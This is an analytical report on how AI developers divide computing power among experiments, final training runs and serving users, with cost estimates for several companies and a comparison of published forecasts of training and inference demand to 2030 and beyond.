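A developer that holds back a large training run, as OpenAI did in August 2026, can use the chips for other work. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its IPO prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The main workloads are experiments, users' requests and final training runs, which take only a small part of the total.

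### Most R&D compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on R&D compute (training plus research). The final training runs for the models it released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025 cost only about $500 million.

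Most of that went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. At 40% utilisation, this gives 2.7e26 FLOP, within the range of 2e26 to 4e26 inferred earlier from the cost of Grok 4.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The two-year assumption is a guess. If we assume three years instead, R&D compute would be $6 billion and final runs would take 8% of it rather than 10%.

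Denain and Wu did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the training FLOP for each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. The last column below gives k, the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute. Here k is measured in dollars, and experiment compute includes data generation.

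| Company | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The rest of the money paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that the companies never released. k is probably lower when measured in FLOP rather than spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. They crash, need debugging and are held up by other experiments. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of a final run, k falls to 4.7 for OpenAI and 1.7 for MiniMax.

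A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it already knows roughly what works. MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's high share also depends on uncertain estimates for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on video. Three companies are too few to show how k changes with distance from the frontier.

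Training compute per model, C, can fall while training demand rises, because final runs use only a small share of R&D compute. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5. If final runs use 10% of R&D compute, halving C frees 5% of R&D compute, and a 5.6% increase in compute for experiments would use that up.

By the same arithmetic, a fivefold rise in C adds only 40% to R&D compute if the compute used for experiments stays the same. It probably grows too, since a trial run has to be large enough to predict how a method will behave in the final one. But no outsider has measured how closely it follows the size of final runs, so a forecaster who multiplies the trend in C by a constant k is guessing that k stays constant.

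### How much compute the leading developers have

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total capacity over several years. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips. It assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, and divides the added power by what each kind of chip draws. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 by the first method and 506,000 by the second. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the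 second.

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
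| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together had about 38% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. That share assumes chips take three months to install after they are sold, so that 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five developers had about half. The remaining chips run advertising and recommendation systems, image and video models, open models and the products of smaller AI companies.

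A compute share measured at one frontier developer can't be applied to the whole industry. If all five frontier developers used half of their compute for R&D, their R&D would use only about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI gives an example in which two leading companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. A developer that wanted more chips for training would then have to take them from serving users or from another part of its research.

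### The measured split between R&D and serving

OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI reports a roughly even split between R&D and inference. Figures for three other companies come from their listing documents, except Anthropic's 2025 figure, which Epoch AI estimated from press reports and calls "somewhat speculative".

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
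|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

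MiniMax and Z.ai had high shares mainly because they had so few paying customers. In one half-year, Z.ai earned $27 million and spent $183 million on R&D compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions, and differences in accounting may make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI's figures probably leave out. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Adding the full 25%, all of it inference, would lower OpenAI's 2025 R&D share from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves its models, so its figures already include that compute.

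R&D compute includes inference as well as training. Anthropic's R&D figure includes the compute its own staff use when they work with Claude. At OpenAI, researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Running those agents is inference, even if they are writing code for experiments. A forecaster who counts all R&D compute as training will overstate training demand, and by more each month if this growth continues.

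### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

Serving a token takes a third of the compute needed to train on it, so serving uses more compute than pre-training once a model has processed over three times as many tokens for users as it trained on. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil compares this figure with a typical training set of around 10 trillion tokens. Training on that set takes as much compute as serving 30 trillion tokens.

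Traffic has grown a great deal since then. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, or about 100 trillion a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If a single model trained on 10 trillion tokens handled all of that traffic, serving would have used more compute than pre-training after seven hours. Google spreads the work over many models, most of them probably small, but the compute needed for serving is now large enough to influence how developers train.

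FLOP counts also understate how long serving occupies chips, for the same reason they understate it when models generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Serving therefore catches up with training sooner in chip-time than in FLOP.

A developer can serve each token with less compute by training a smaller model on more data until it performs as well as a larger one. Erdil cites 2023 estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson that this trade can reach 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute for 0.7 orders of magnitude less inference compute. At that limit, the developer uses about 16 times the training compute and a fifth of the inference compute.

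| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2e24 FLOP | 1.9e25 FLOP |
| Compute per served token | 2e11 FLOP | 4e10 FLOP |
| Total after serving 1,000 trillion tokens | 2.0e26 FLOP | 5.9e25 FLOP |

The smaller model uses less compute overall, counting both training and serving, after about 110 trillion served tokens. By 1,000 trillion, its total is 70% lower than the larger model's, although it took 16 times as much compute to train and is no more capable.

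This example is at the extreme end of the range, and 160 trillion tokens may be more good data than a developer can find. Smaller reductions in model size need much less extra training compute. Starting from the size that minimises training compute, making the model slightly smaller adds almost none, because the curve of compute against model size is flat at its lowest point. Developers do train models well below that size. The Chinchilla rule, which considers only training compute, gives about 20 training tokens per parameter, while Reflection trained Beam on about 1,000 per active parameter. The comparison is loose because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, and the rule was not made for those.

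Heavy use therefore raises the training compute (C) needed to reach a given capability, which offsets part of the compute savings from better algorithms. This effect can't continue indefinitely, because each further reduction in model size requires more extra data than the last.

### Erdil's argument for similar shares

Erdil used this tradeoff between training and inference to predict how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times the training compute lets it serve users equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 to 20. A developer that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference can save as much by training less and letting the model work longer on each answer.

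The exchange rate need not be one for one. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, I, at the same performance. A small step along this curve raises C in proportion to β × C and lowers I in proportion to α × I. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel:

β × C = α × I

Training's share of the total is then α / (α + β). If using ten times more training compute allows a hundredfold cut in inference compute, α is 2, β is 1, and training should take two thirds of the total, or 200 of every 300 units. A developer that had split 300 units evenly could raise training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut inference compute by 0.2, and get the same performance with 283 units.

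Applying the rule to the ranges that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated gives these shares:

| Technique | Training compute (orders of magnitude) | Inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

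These are averages over the whole range of each technique, but the rule depends on the exchange rate at the developer's current point in that range. Still, the shares are all fairly close to a half. One side would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the estimates is close to that.

Erdil assumes that the developer knows in advance how many people will use the model, and that it can still trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. He considers the second assumption the most likely to fail. Once a developer has made its model as small as the data allow and has exhausted the other techniques, more training can't reduce inference compute any further, and serving users can grow to take most of the compute. Erdil also notes that inference may run into limits on memory speed, and that computing gets cheaper over time, which favours spending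 on inference because it happens later.

Rapid growth raises training's share of compute. Suppose a developer uses equal amounts of compute to train and serve each model, serves it six months after training it, and doubles the compute for each new model. While it serves one model with 1 unit, it trains the next with 2. Training then takes two thirds of its compute at any moment, even though each model uses equal amounts for both over its lifetime. If growth stops, training's share falls to half.

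Experiments are a bigger gap in the argument, because Erdil compares inference with the compute for training a model and doesn't treat experiments separately. If each unit of training compute requires k units of experiments, it effectively costs 1 + k times as much, and the rule gives the combined share of training and experiments. If the amount of experiments doesn't depend on training compute, only the final run should match inference. In 2024 OpenAI spent 3.6 times as much on inference as on final runs, and 2.8 times as much on R&D as on inference. An even split between R&D and inference in 2025 would fit the rule with experiments included. But in both years final runs and inference were within a factor of ten of each other, and Erdil ruled out only larger gaps. The argument explains why neither training nor inference has shrunk to almost nothing, but it isn't precise enough to predict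 whether R&D will take 40% or 70% of compute.

If developers can trade training compute for inference compute one for one, they minimize total compute after a tenfold increase in use by multiplying training compute by √10, or about 3.2. Each answer then takes 3.2 times less compute, so total inference compute also rises 3.2-fold. In this model, serving more users doesn't displace training, because more use justifies training the model further.

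### Does serving users crowd out training?

In practice, a developer has a fixed number of chips in any given month, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. If customer use grows faster than the supply of chips, the developer may have to move some from training to serving customers. But it can also use revenue from customers to rent more chips for both.

The case for crowding out looks strong when measured in tokens. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It counted 3.4 million of these Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and calibrated the results against 111 tests on real hardware. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million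 a second for prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions can easily reach.

Epoch AI found that this computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process has grown about tenfold. Suppose a developer uses half its capacity to serve users, its token volume grows tenfold in a year, and each token takes as much compute as before. Serving would then need five times the developer's original capacity, but the developer would have only 3.4 times, so it couldn't meet demand even if it stopped all research.

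However, tokens do get cheaper to produce. To keep the split unchanged in this example, the developer has to cut the compute per token about threefold a year beyond what new chips save. Smaller models can provide some of that cut, and so can chips and software suited to the work. Epoch AI doesn't know what sizes of model produced the tokens, though, so the tenfold token growth may already reflect the use of smaller models. Epoch AI reports that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

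Even so, prices suggest that chips were scarce in 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% early in the year, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times. If serving users crowded out training anywhere, it should have done so under these conditions.

Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the bill in the first period and at most 27% in the second. Estimates by Tom's Hardware imply that more than two thirds of the increase went to training, research and internal use, even after allowing for people who use Claude free.

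Anthropic made this choice even though it says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers, yet it used at least two thirds of its compute for other purposes. It must have expected research to be worth more than the sales it gave up.

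The figures measure money, not chips, and they cover one company over two half-years. Tom's Hardware estimated part of the division, because the prospectus doesn't say how Anthropic allocates its compute. A large increase in Anthropic staff's use of Claude would look the same in these accounts as a large increase in training.

Revenue clearly helped to pay for the expansion, but with a delay. Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier and compute costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had ordered most of the chips it was using before it knew how fast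 sales would grow. Its growth was limited by the supply of chips rather than by money. At the end of June it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, many times its compute bill for the half-year, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

OpenAI is the better example of crowding out, at least by share. R&D fell from about three quarters of its compute in 2024 to about half in 2025, when it was serving roughly a billion people. Serving users slowed the growth of R&D compute, but OpenAI's total compute grew so fast that the amount for R&D still increased. If those yearly shares also applied in December, R&D had about 285,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 870,000 at the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but there is no reliable figure for how it is dividing that compute.

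If demand for Anthropic's products weakened, the company could have spare chips for training in the short run but less money to order the next ones. Over the first three quarters of 2026, its quarterly revenue climbed from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if demand is close to saturation. Tom's Hardware puts those commitments at about $800 billion, and several of the largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips.

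## How published compute forecasts treat training

None of the published forecasts compared here holds training compute flat. Most let it grow more slowly than inference, and a few leave it out or don't separate it from other uses. Anthropic and OpenAI know how their own chips are divided between research and customers, but people forecasting demand for the whole sector usually don't, so they have to make some assumption about training. They could hold it flat because nobody can tell whether it will rise or fall. Banks and consultancies also sell private forecasts, some of which may do this, but there are no grounds for calling it common practice.

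### Quantities that do stay constant

In three forecasts some measure of training stays constant for a while, for other reasons.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* holds training runs at about 40% of a leading company's compute from 2024 to 2026. The 2024 figure is his estimate for OpenAI. He cites a pre-training run of about 3e26 FLOP, or 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together these would use about 5e26 FLOP, a fifth of the 2.5e27 he assumes for the company that year, so the 40% must include other runs that he doesn't describe. He expects the share to "fluctuate around 40%" for the next two years but gives no reason.

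In 2027 the share falls, because in the scenario AI systems do much of the company's research and need compute for experiments. The table converts Dean's shares into FLOP. R&D here means training runs, experiments and data generation.

| | 2026, average quarter | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total (FLOP) | 1e28 | 2e28 | 2.5e28 | 3e28 | 4e28 |
| Share in training runs | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
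| Training runs (FLOP) | 4e27 | 6e27 | 6.8e27 | 6.6e27 | 8e27 |
| Share in R&D | 66% | 71% | 71% | 72% | 77% |

In Dean's scenario, training compute stays nearly constant for most of 2027, while its share of total compute falls by a third and the share for all R&D rises. A forecaster could use the scenario to support a constant level of training, a falling training share or a rising R&D share, depending on which row they copy.

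Dean's forecast of total compute has held up better than his forecast of how it would be divided. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of that year have a midpoint of 1.06 million. But he also projected that a single model would be trained with 4e27 FLOP by February 2026, when the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at 5e26. By Epoch AI's figures, about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs, and far more went to experiments than the 4% that Dean allows. Part of the difference may come from labeling, since a trial run or an abandoned model could count as either training or an experiment. Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess.

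McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that training will draw 62.2 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, up from 23.1 in 2025, while all data centres together grow from 82.3 to 219 gigawatts. Both grow 22% a year, so training's share of data-centre power stays at 28%. The steady share looks like a coincidence, since ordinary computing grows 11% a year and inference 35%, and their combined power grows about as fast as training's. Training's share of AI power alone falls from 53% to 40%.

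*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the number of models instead of their compute. It projects 103 to 306 models above 1e25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 1e26 (90% intervals). The number of new models passing these fixed thresholds rises each year, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI made a similar projection for fixed thresholds, using inputs such as investment and the distribution of compute among models. It projected 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

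That would make n, the number of final runs, roughly constant near the frontier. But training demand is n × C × (1 + k), where C is the compute per final run and k accounts for experiments, so forecast demand can still multiply every year as C grows, even if the number of models stays flat.

### Market forecasts agree on growth but not on the crossover

Market researchers usually forecast money or electrical power. S&P Global (2026) projects revenue from AI infrastructure. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) covers spending on managed AI platforms. Their growth rates are almost the same as McKinsey's. Futurum's rates, and the year inference overtakes training in McKinsey's forecast, are calculated from the published start and end values.

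| Forecast | Training, 2025 to 2030 | Growth of training per year | Growth of inference per year | Training's share of the two | Inference overtakes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 23.1 to 62.2 GW | 22% | 35% | 53% to 40% | about 2026 |
| S&P Global | $127 billion to $336 billion | 21% | 39% | 56% to 39% | 2027 |
| Futurum Group | $16.3 billion to $42.2 billion | 21% | 36% | 41% to 28% | 2025 |

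The agreement among these forecasts is limited evidence that they are right, because analysts read the same company announcements and may share assumptions. The forecasts also measure different things. Futurum's $16.3 billion for training in 2025 is about an eighth of S&P Global's figure. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent around $12 billion on R&D compute that year, so Futurum must leave out much of what the largest developers use. S&P Global's figure includes fine-tuning, much of which may be done by ordinary companies adapting models that others trained.

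ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* puts the crossover much later. It forecasts 46 gigawatts of cloud capacity for inference and 36 for training in 2035. ABI's 2035 training figure is little more than half of McKinsey's for 2030. ABI expects wider use by companies, cheaper tokens and better returns to draw cloud operators towards inference, but still expects training to grow strongly.

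None of these categories exactly matches training demand as defined in this report. An analyst who classifies chips by what they are running could count the text generation in reinforcement learning and synthetic data production as inference. If inference overtakes training in such figures, that doesn't show that developers have begun to use most of their compute for customers.

Growth of 21% or 22% a year in revenue or power implies faster growth in FLOP if chips keep improving. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, McKinsey's 22% growth in power allows training compute to grow 1.7x a year, or about 14-fold from 2025 to 2030. S&P Global's 21% growth in revenue gives 1.8x a year if performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year. With n and k constant, C would then grow about as fast as it did for the leading models between 2023 and 2025, which was 1.6x a year. The largest runs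 have grown 5x a year, so these forecasts imply that their growth will slow, although none of the figures is a forecast of C itself.

McKinsey's total is also hard to reconcile with the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI project for a single training run in 2030. Suppose a developer always has one such run under way and uses three times the run's power for experiments. Four developers would then draw 64 gigawatts if each run used 4 gigawatts, and one developer would draw the same amount if its run used 16. That is slightly more than McKinsey allows for all training in the world. Either the largest runs will be near the low end of the projected range, or McKinsey's figure for training is too low.

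Some widely read forecasts discuss training without quantifying it. The bank UBS names three sources of demand: training by model developers, inference for consumer products, and companies' own AI applications. In its public summary, UBS gives no growth rate for training, but expects training and consumer use to sustain demand for chips for years. It considered it unlikely that both would cool before companies began spending heavily. According to *How large could the compute demand for GenAI inference become?* (2025), a news report on the bank's views, UBS also expects inference to overtake training as the main driver of demand.

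Deloitte comes closer to predicting a direction, saying that demand for compute to train new models is probably still growing, but more slowly than in 2023 and 2024. It separately discusses techniques that improve a model after training, so the slowdown seems to concern pre-training. Total training compute per model could still grow at the old rate if reinforcement learning made up the difference.

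### Britain's forecast, built on training costs

DSIT (2025), an evidence annex to the British government's Compute Roadmap, uses a model that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from McKinsey. McKinsey estimated training and inference separately.

For training, McKinsey began with the known costs of developers such as OpenAI and estimated others from their market position. It extended the past growth of these costs to 2030 and converted the result to power:

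training power = training cost ÷ operating cost per watt

From 2031 to 2035, the forecast followed expectations for the global market. For business use of AI, it estimated spending from adoption rates by industry and converted that spending to power in the same way. For consumers, it multiplied the number of daily interactions with a language model by the compute each one needs.

Converting between training cost and power can produce large errors. DSIT puts operating costs in London at £9.5 per watt, so £1 billion of training cost corresponds to about 0.1 gigawatts. It also puts the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at about £9.5 billion, assuming this would take a 1-gigawatt data centre. But elsewhere in the same document, DSIT estimates GPT-4's training power at 10 to 100 megawatts, which would cost between £95 million and £950 million at the same rate.

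DSIT forecasts that total British demand for computing, including ordinary data-centre work, will rise from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 9.6 in 2035 in its medium scenario, with a range from 7.4 to 13.6. Inference's share rises from 16% in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. DSIT doesn't give a share for training, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Ordinary computing takes 32% in the low-demand scenario and 18% in the high one. If inference takes 57% and 71% in those same scenarios, about 11% is left in both for training and all other AI work, which is 0.8 gigawatts in the low scenario and 1.5 in the high one.

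The corresponding 2024 figure was roughly 0.3 gigawatts, if AI took a third of the total and inference still took 16%. Training's power demand therefore probably rises several-fold while its share falls. That growth is much slower than the past growth of training costs, which DSIT puts at 2.6x a year since 2016, a rate that would multiply costs by 119 over five years. DSIT doesn't say which rate McKinsey used, but McKinsey can't have applied this one to all training in Britain.

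The British figure for training is probably small because developers can train models elsewhere. DSIT notes that training can run abroad because it tolerates delays of more than 100 milliseconds between the user and the data centre. Developers also have good reason to train outside Britain, where electricity for data centres cost about four times as much as in the United States in 2023. The small figure is therefore compatible with very large training runs in Texas.

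DSIT says Britain could be short of up to 5 gigawatts by 2030, with 3.3 gigawatts of supply and up to 8.5 of demand. In the case McKinsey considers most likely, demand is 6.3 gigawatts and the gap is 3. These figures exclude significant growth in frontier training in Britain, according to DSIT. A single training run at the low end of Epoch AI's range would more than double the 3-gigawatt gap.

DSIT recognises that better models could raise or lower demand for compute. A larger advance than DeepSeek's could let Britain meet its needs with less compute, or make AI useful enough that more people adopt it. DSIT responded to uncertainty by publishing low, medium and high scenarios rather than holding anything flat.

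### Leaving training out

Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, asked whether generative AI would cause a lasting chip shortage. Their model, published by the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, combines high demand with moderate supply. They found that generative AI would need only about 34% of the world's data-centre AI compute by 2028, but all of the demand in that figure is inference.

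The forecast by Azhar and colleagues accounts for training only through the size of the models people use. It assumes that training compute grows about 5x a year and that developers divide the increase equally between parameters and data, so each grows by √5, or 2.24x, a year. At that rate, the newest models go from GPT-4's roughly 277 billion active parameters to about 15 trillion in five years. Users don't all switch to the newest model, so the average prompt in 2028 uses 5 trillion parameters, and AI agents use models with about 3 trillion.

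The other inputs are assumptions about use. By 2028, 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 30% of large ones use generative AI substantially. Each employee at these firms initially uses 10,000 tokens a day. An agent working alongside them uses 500,000 a day in 2025 and about 2 million in 2028. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one such agent uses 1.2e19 FLOP a day. Agents account for most of the projected demand.

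Compute supply grows from 7e28 FLOP in 2023 to about 4e30 in 2028. The rounded total for demand is 2e30, which would be half of supply rather than 34%, so the percentage presumably comes from unrounded figures. Azhar and colleagues hold some inputs constant, such as the 30 AI-generated advertisements that each Meta user sees every day, but their model assigns no compute to training.

They concentrated on inference because few companies train large models, while very many will use them, and because inference can run on less specialised chips. They also calculate that 100 million people making one medium-length request a day would use as much compute in 100 days as Google needed to train its Gemini Ultra model. That training figure covers only the final run. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments cost about nine times as much as final runs. If the same ratio held for Gemini Ultra, those requests would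 take nearly three years to use as much compute as the experiments and the final run combined.

Adding training to the model could reverse its conclusion. If training compute grows 5x a year for five years from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, one run will take about 6e28 FLOP, which is only 1.6% of the supply in 2028. If experiments take nine times as much compute as the run itself, a developer making one such run would need 16% of the supply. Four developers would need 63% and inference takes another 34%, which leaves about 3%. The ratio of nine is based on spending and may be lower in FLOP, but the spare capacity that Azhar and colleagues found depends on leaving training out. Their list of things that could still cause a shortage (a surge in consumer demand, a break in the chip supply chain and a lack of energy) does not include training.

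Epoch AI's 2026 calculation of how many tokens the newest chips could serve also left out training, but it led to the opposite conclusion, that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents that work with long texts. Epoch AI expects prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Leaving out training makes the conclusion more conservative, because any chips that developers keep for training would worsen the shortage.

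### Forecasting the total without dividing it

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about European AI policy, forecasts the supply of AI compute without splitting it between training and inference. Its estimate rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2x to 1.25x, mainly because chipmakers can't get enough of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. As a check, the forecast assumes about 700 of these machines in 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031.

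The forecast splits the total by region to show who will control AI compute. It assigns a little under 70% to the United States, 15% to China, 11% to the rest of the world and about 5% to Europe. Regional shares also depend on the unit used. China has about 11.5% of today's compute measured in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work.

A supply forecast still implies a limit on training. Once total capacity grows only 1.25x a year, training capacity in gigawatts can grow faster than that only by using capacity that would otherwise go to inference.

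Forecasts of total compute demand differ enough to outweigh disagreements about training's share. Bain puts worldwide compute requirements at 200 gigawatts in 2030. McKinsey projects 155 gigawatts for AI alone. According to *Europe 2031*, the group behind *AI 2027* estimated 435 gigawatts for the same year. If training took 20% of that 435 gigawatts, it would draw 87 gigawatts, more than the 62 gigawatts McKinsey reaches with a 40% share.

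### The forecasts compared

Dates are those of publication, except for McKinsey's global forecast, where the years are those it covers.

| Forecast | Date | Unit | Treatment of training | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azhar and colleagues | September 2024 | FLOP a year | left out of demand; used only to project model size | inference will exceed training and can use less specialised chips |
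| Dean | April 2025 | share of one company's compute | constant 40% share to 2026, then down to 20%; level rises | estimate of OpenAI's use in 2024; research automation from 2027 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | April 2025 | number of models | more models above fixed thresholds; 14 to 16 a year near the frontier | a result of the projection, not an assumption |
| Epoch AI, model counts | May 2025 | number of models | 10 above 1e26 FLOP by 2026, over 200 by 2030 | follows from investment and the distribution of compute |
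| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2025 | GW for one run | past growth in compute extended to 2030 | trend, adjusted for efficiency and length of run |
| DSIT, model by McKinsey | 2025 | GW in Britain | past cost growth extended; headline gap excludes significant frontier growth | historical costs; none stated for the exclusion |
| UBS | 2025 | compute capacity by use | one of three sources of demand; no public figure | new models should sustain demand for chips |
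| McKinsey, global | 2025–2030 | GW | grows 22% a year; 28% of all data-centre power in both years | – |
| S&P Global | May 2026 | revenue in dollars | grows 21% a year, including fine-tuning | companies are moving from trials to autonomous agents, which favours inference |
| ABI Research | May 2026 | GW in the cloud | grows to 36 GW in 2035 | inference grows faster as adoption and returns improve |
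| Futurum Group | August 2026 | spending in dollars | grows 21% a year; share falls from 41% to 28% | – |
| *Europe 2031* | 2026 | GW | no split by use | the forecast concerns supply and regional shares |

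## Whether holding training flat is a sound assumption

The published forecasts don't hold training demand flat, but a forecaster could still argue for doing so. Here "flat" means that developers use the same total number of FLOP each year for final runs and experiments combined. This assumption is somewhat reasonable over a year or so. Over longer periods, the error could be much larger in one direction than in the other.

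### The arguments for a constant level

The main argument for holding training demand flat is that if forecasters can't tell whether training compute will rise or fall, a forecast of no change seems to favour neither direction. Better algorithms can reduce training compute, while competition, longer reinforcement learning and heavier use increase it. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) lists efficiency both as a reason growth in training compute could slow and as a reason it could continue.

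The forces pushing training demand up and down don't necessarily cancel out, so not knowing which is stronger is no reason to assume demand will stay flat. These forces have acted on training for years, so past growth already reflects their net effect. EPRI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2x a year since 2018.

That doesn't prove compute will keep rising at the same rate. EPRI calls its extrapolation to 2030 a simplification. It thinks growth must slow by the 2030s unless the economy changes drastically, because costs and power needs that double every year rise a thousandfold in a decade. But compute would still rise under slower growth, and a flat forecast assumes that it has already stopped rising.

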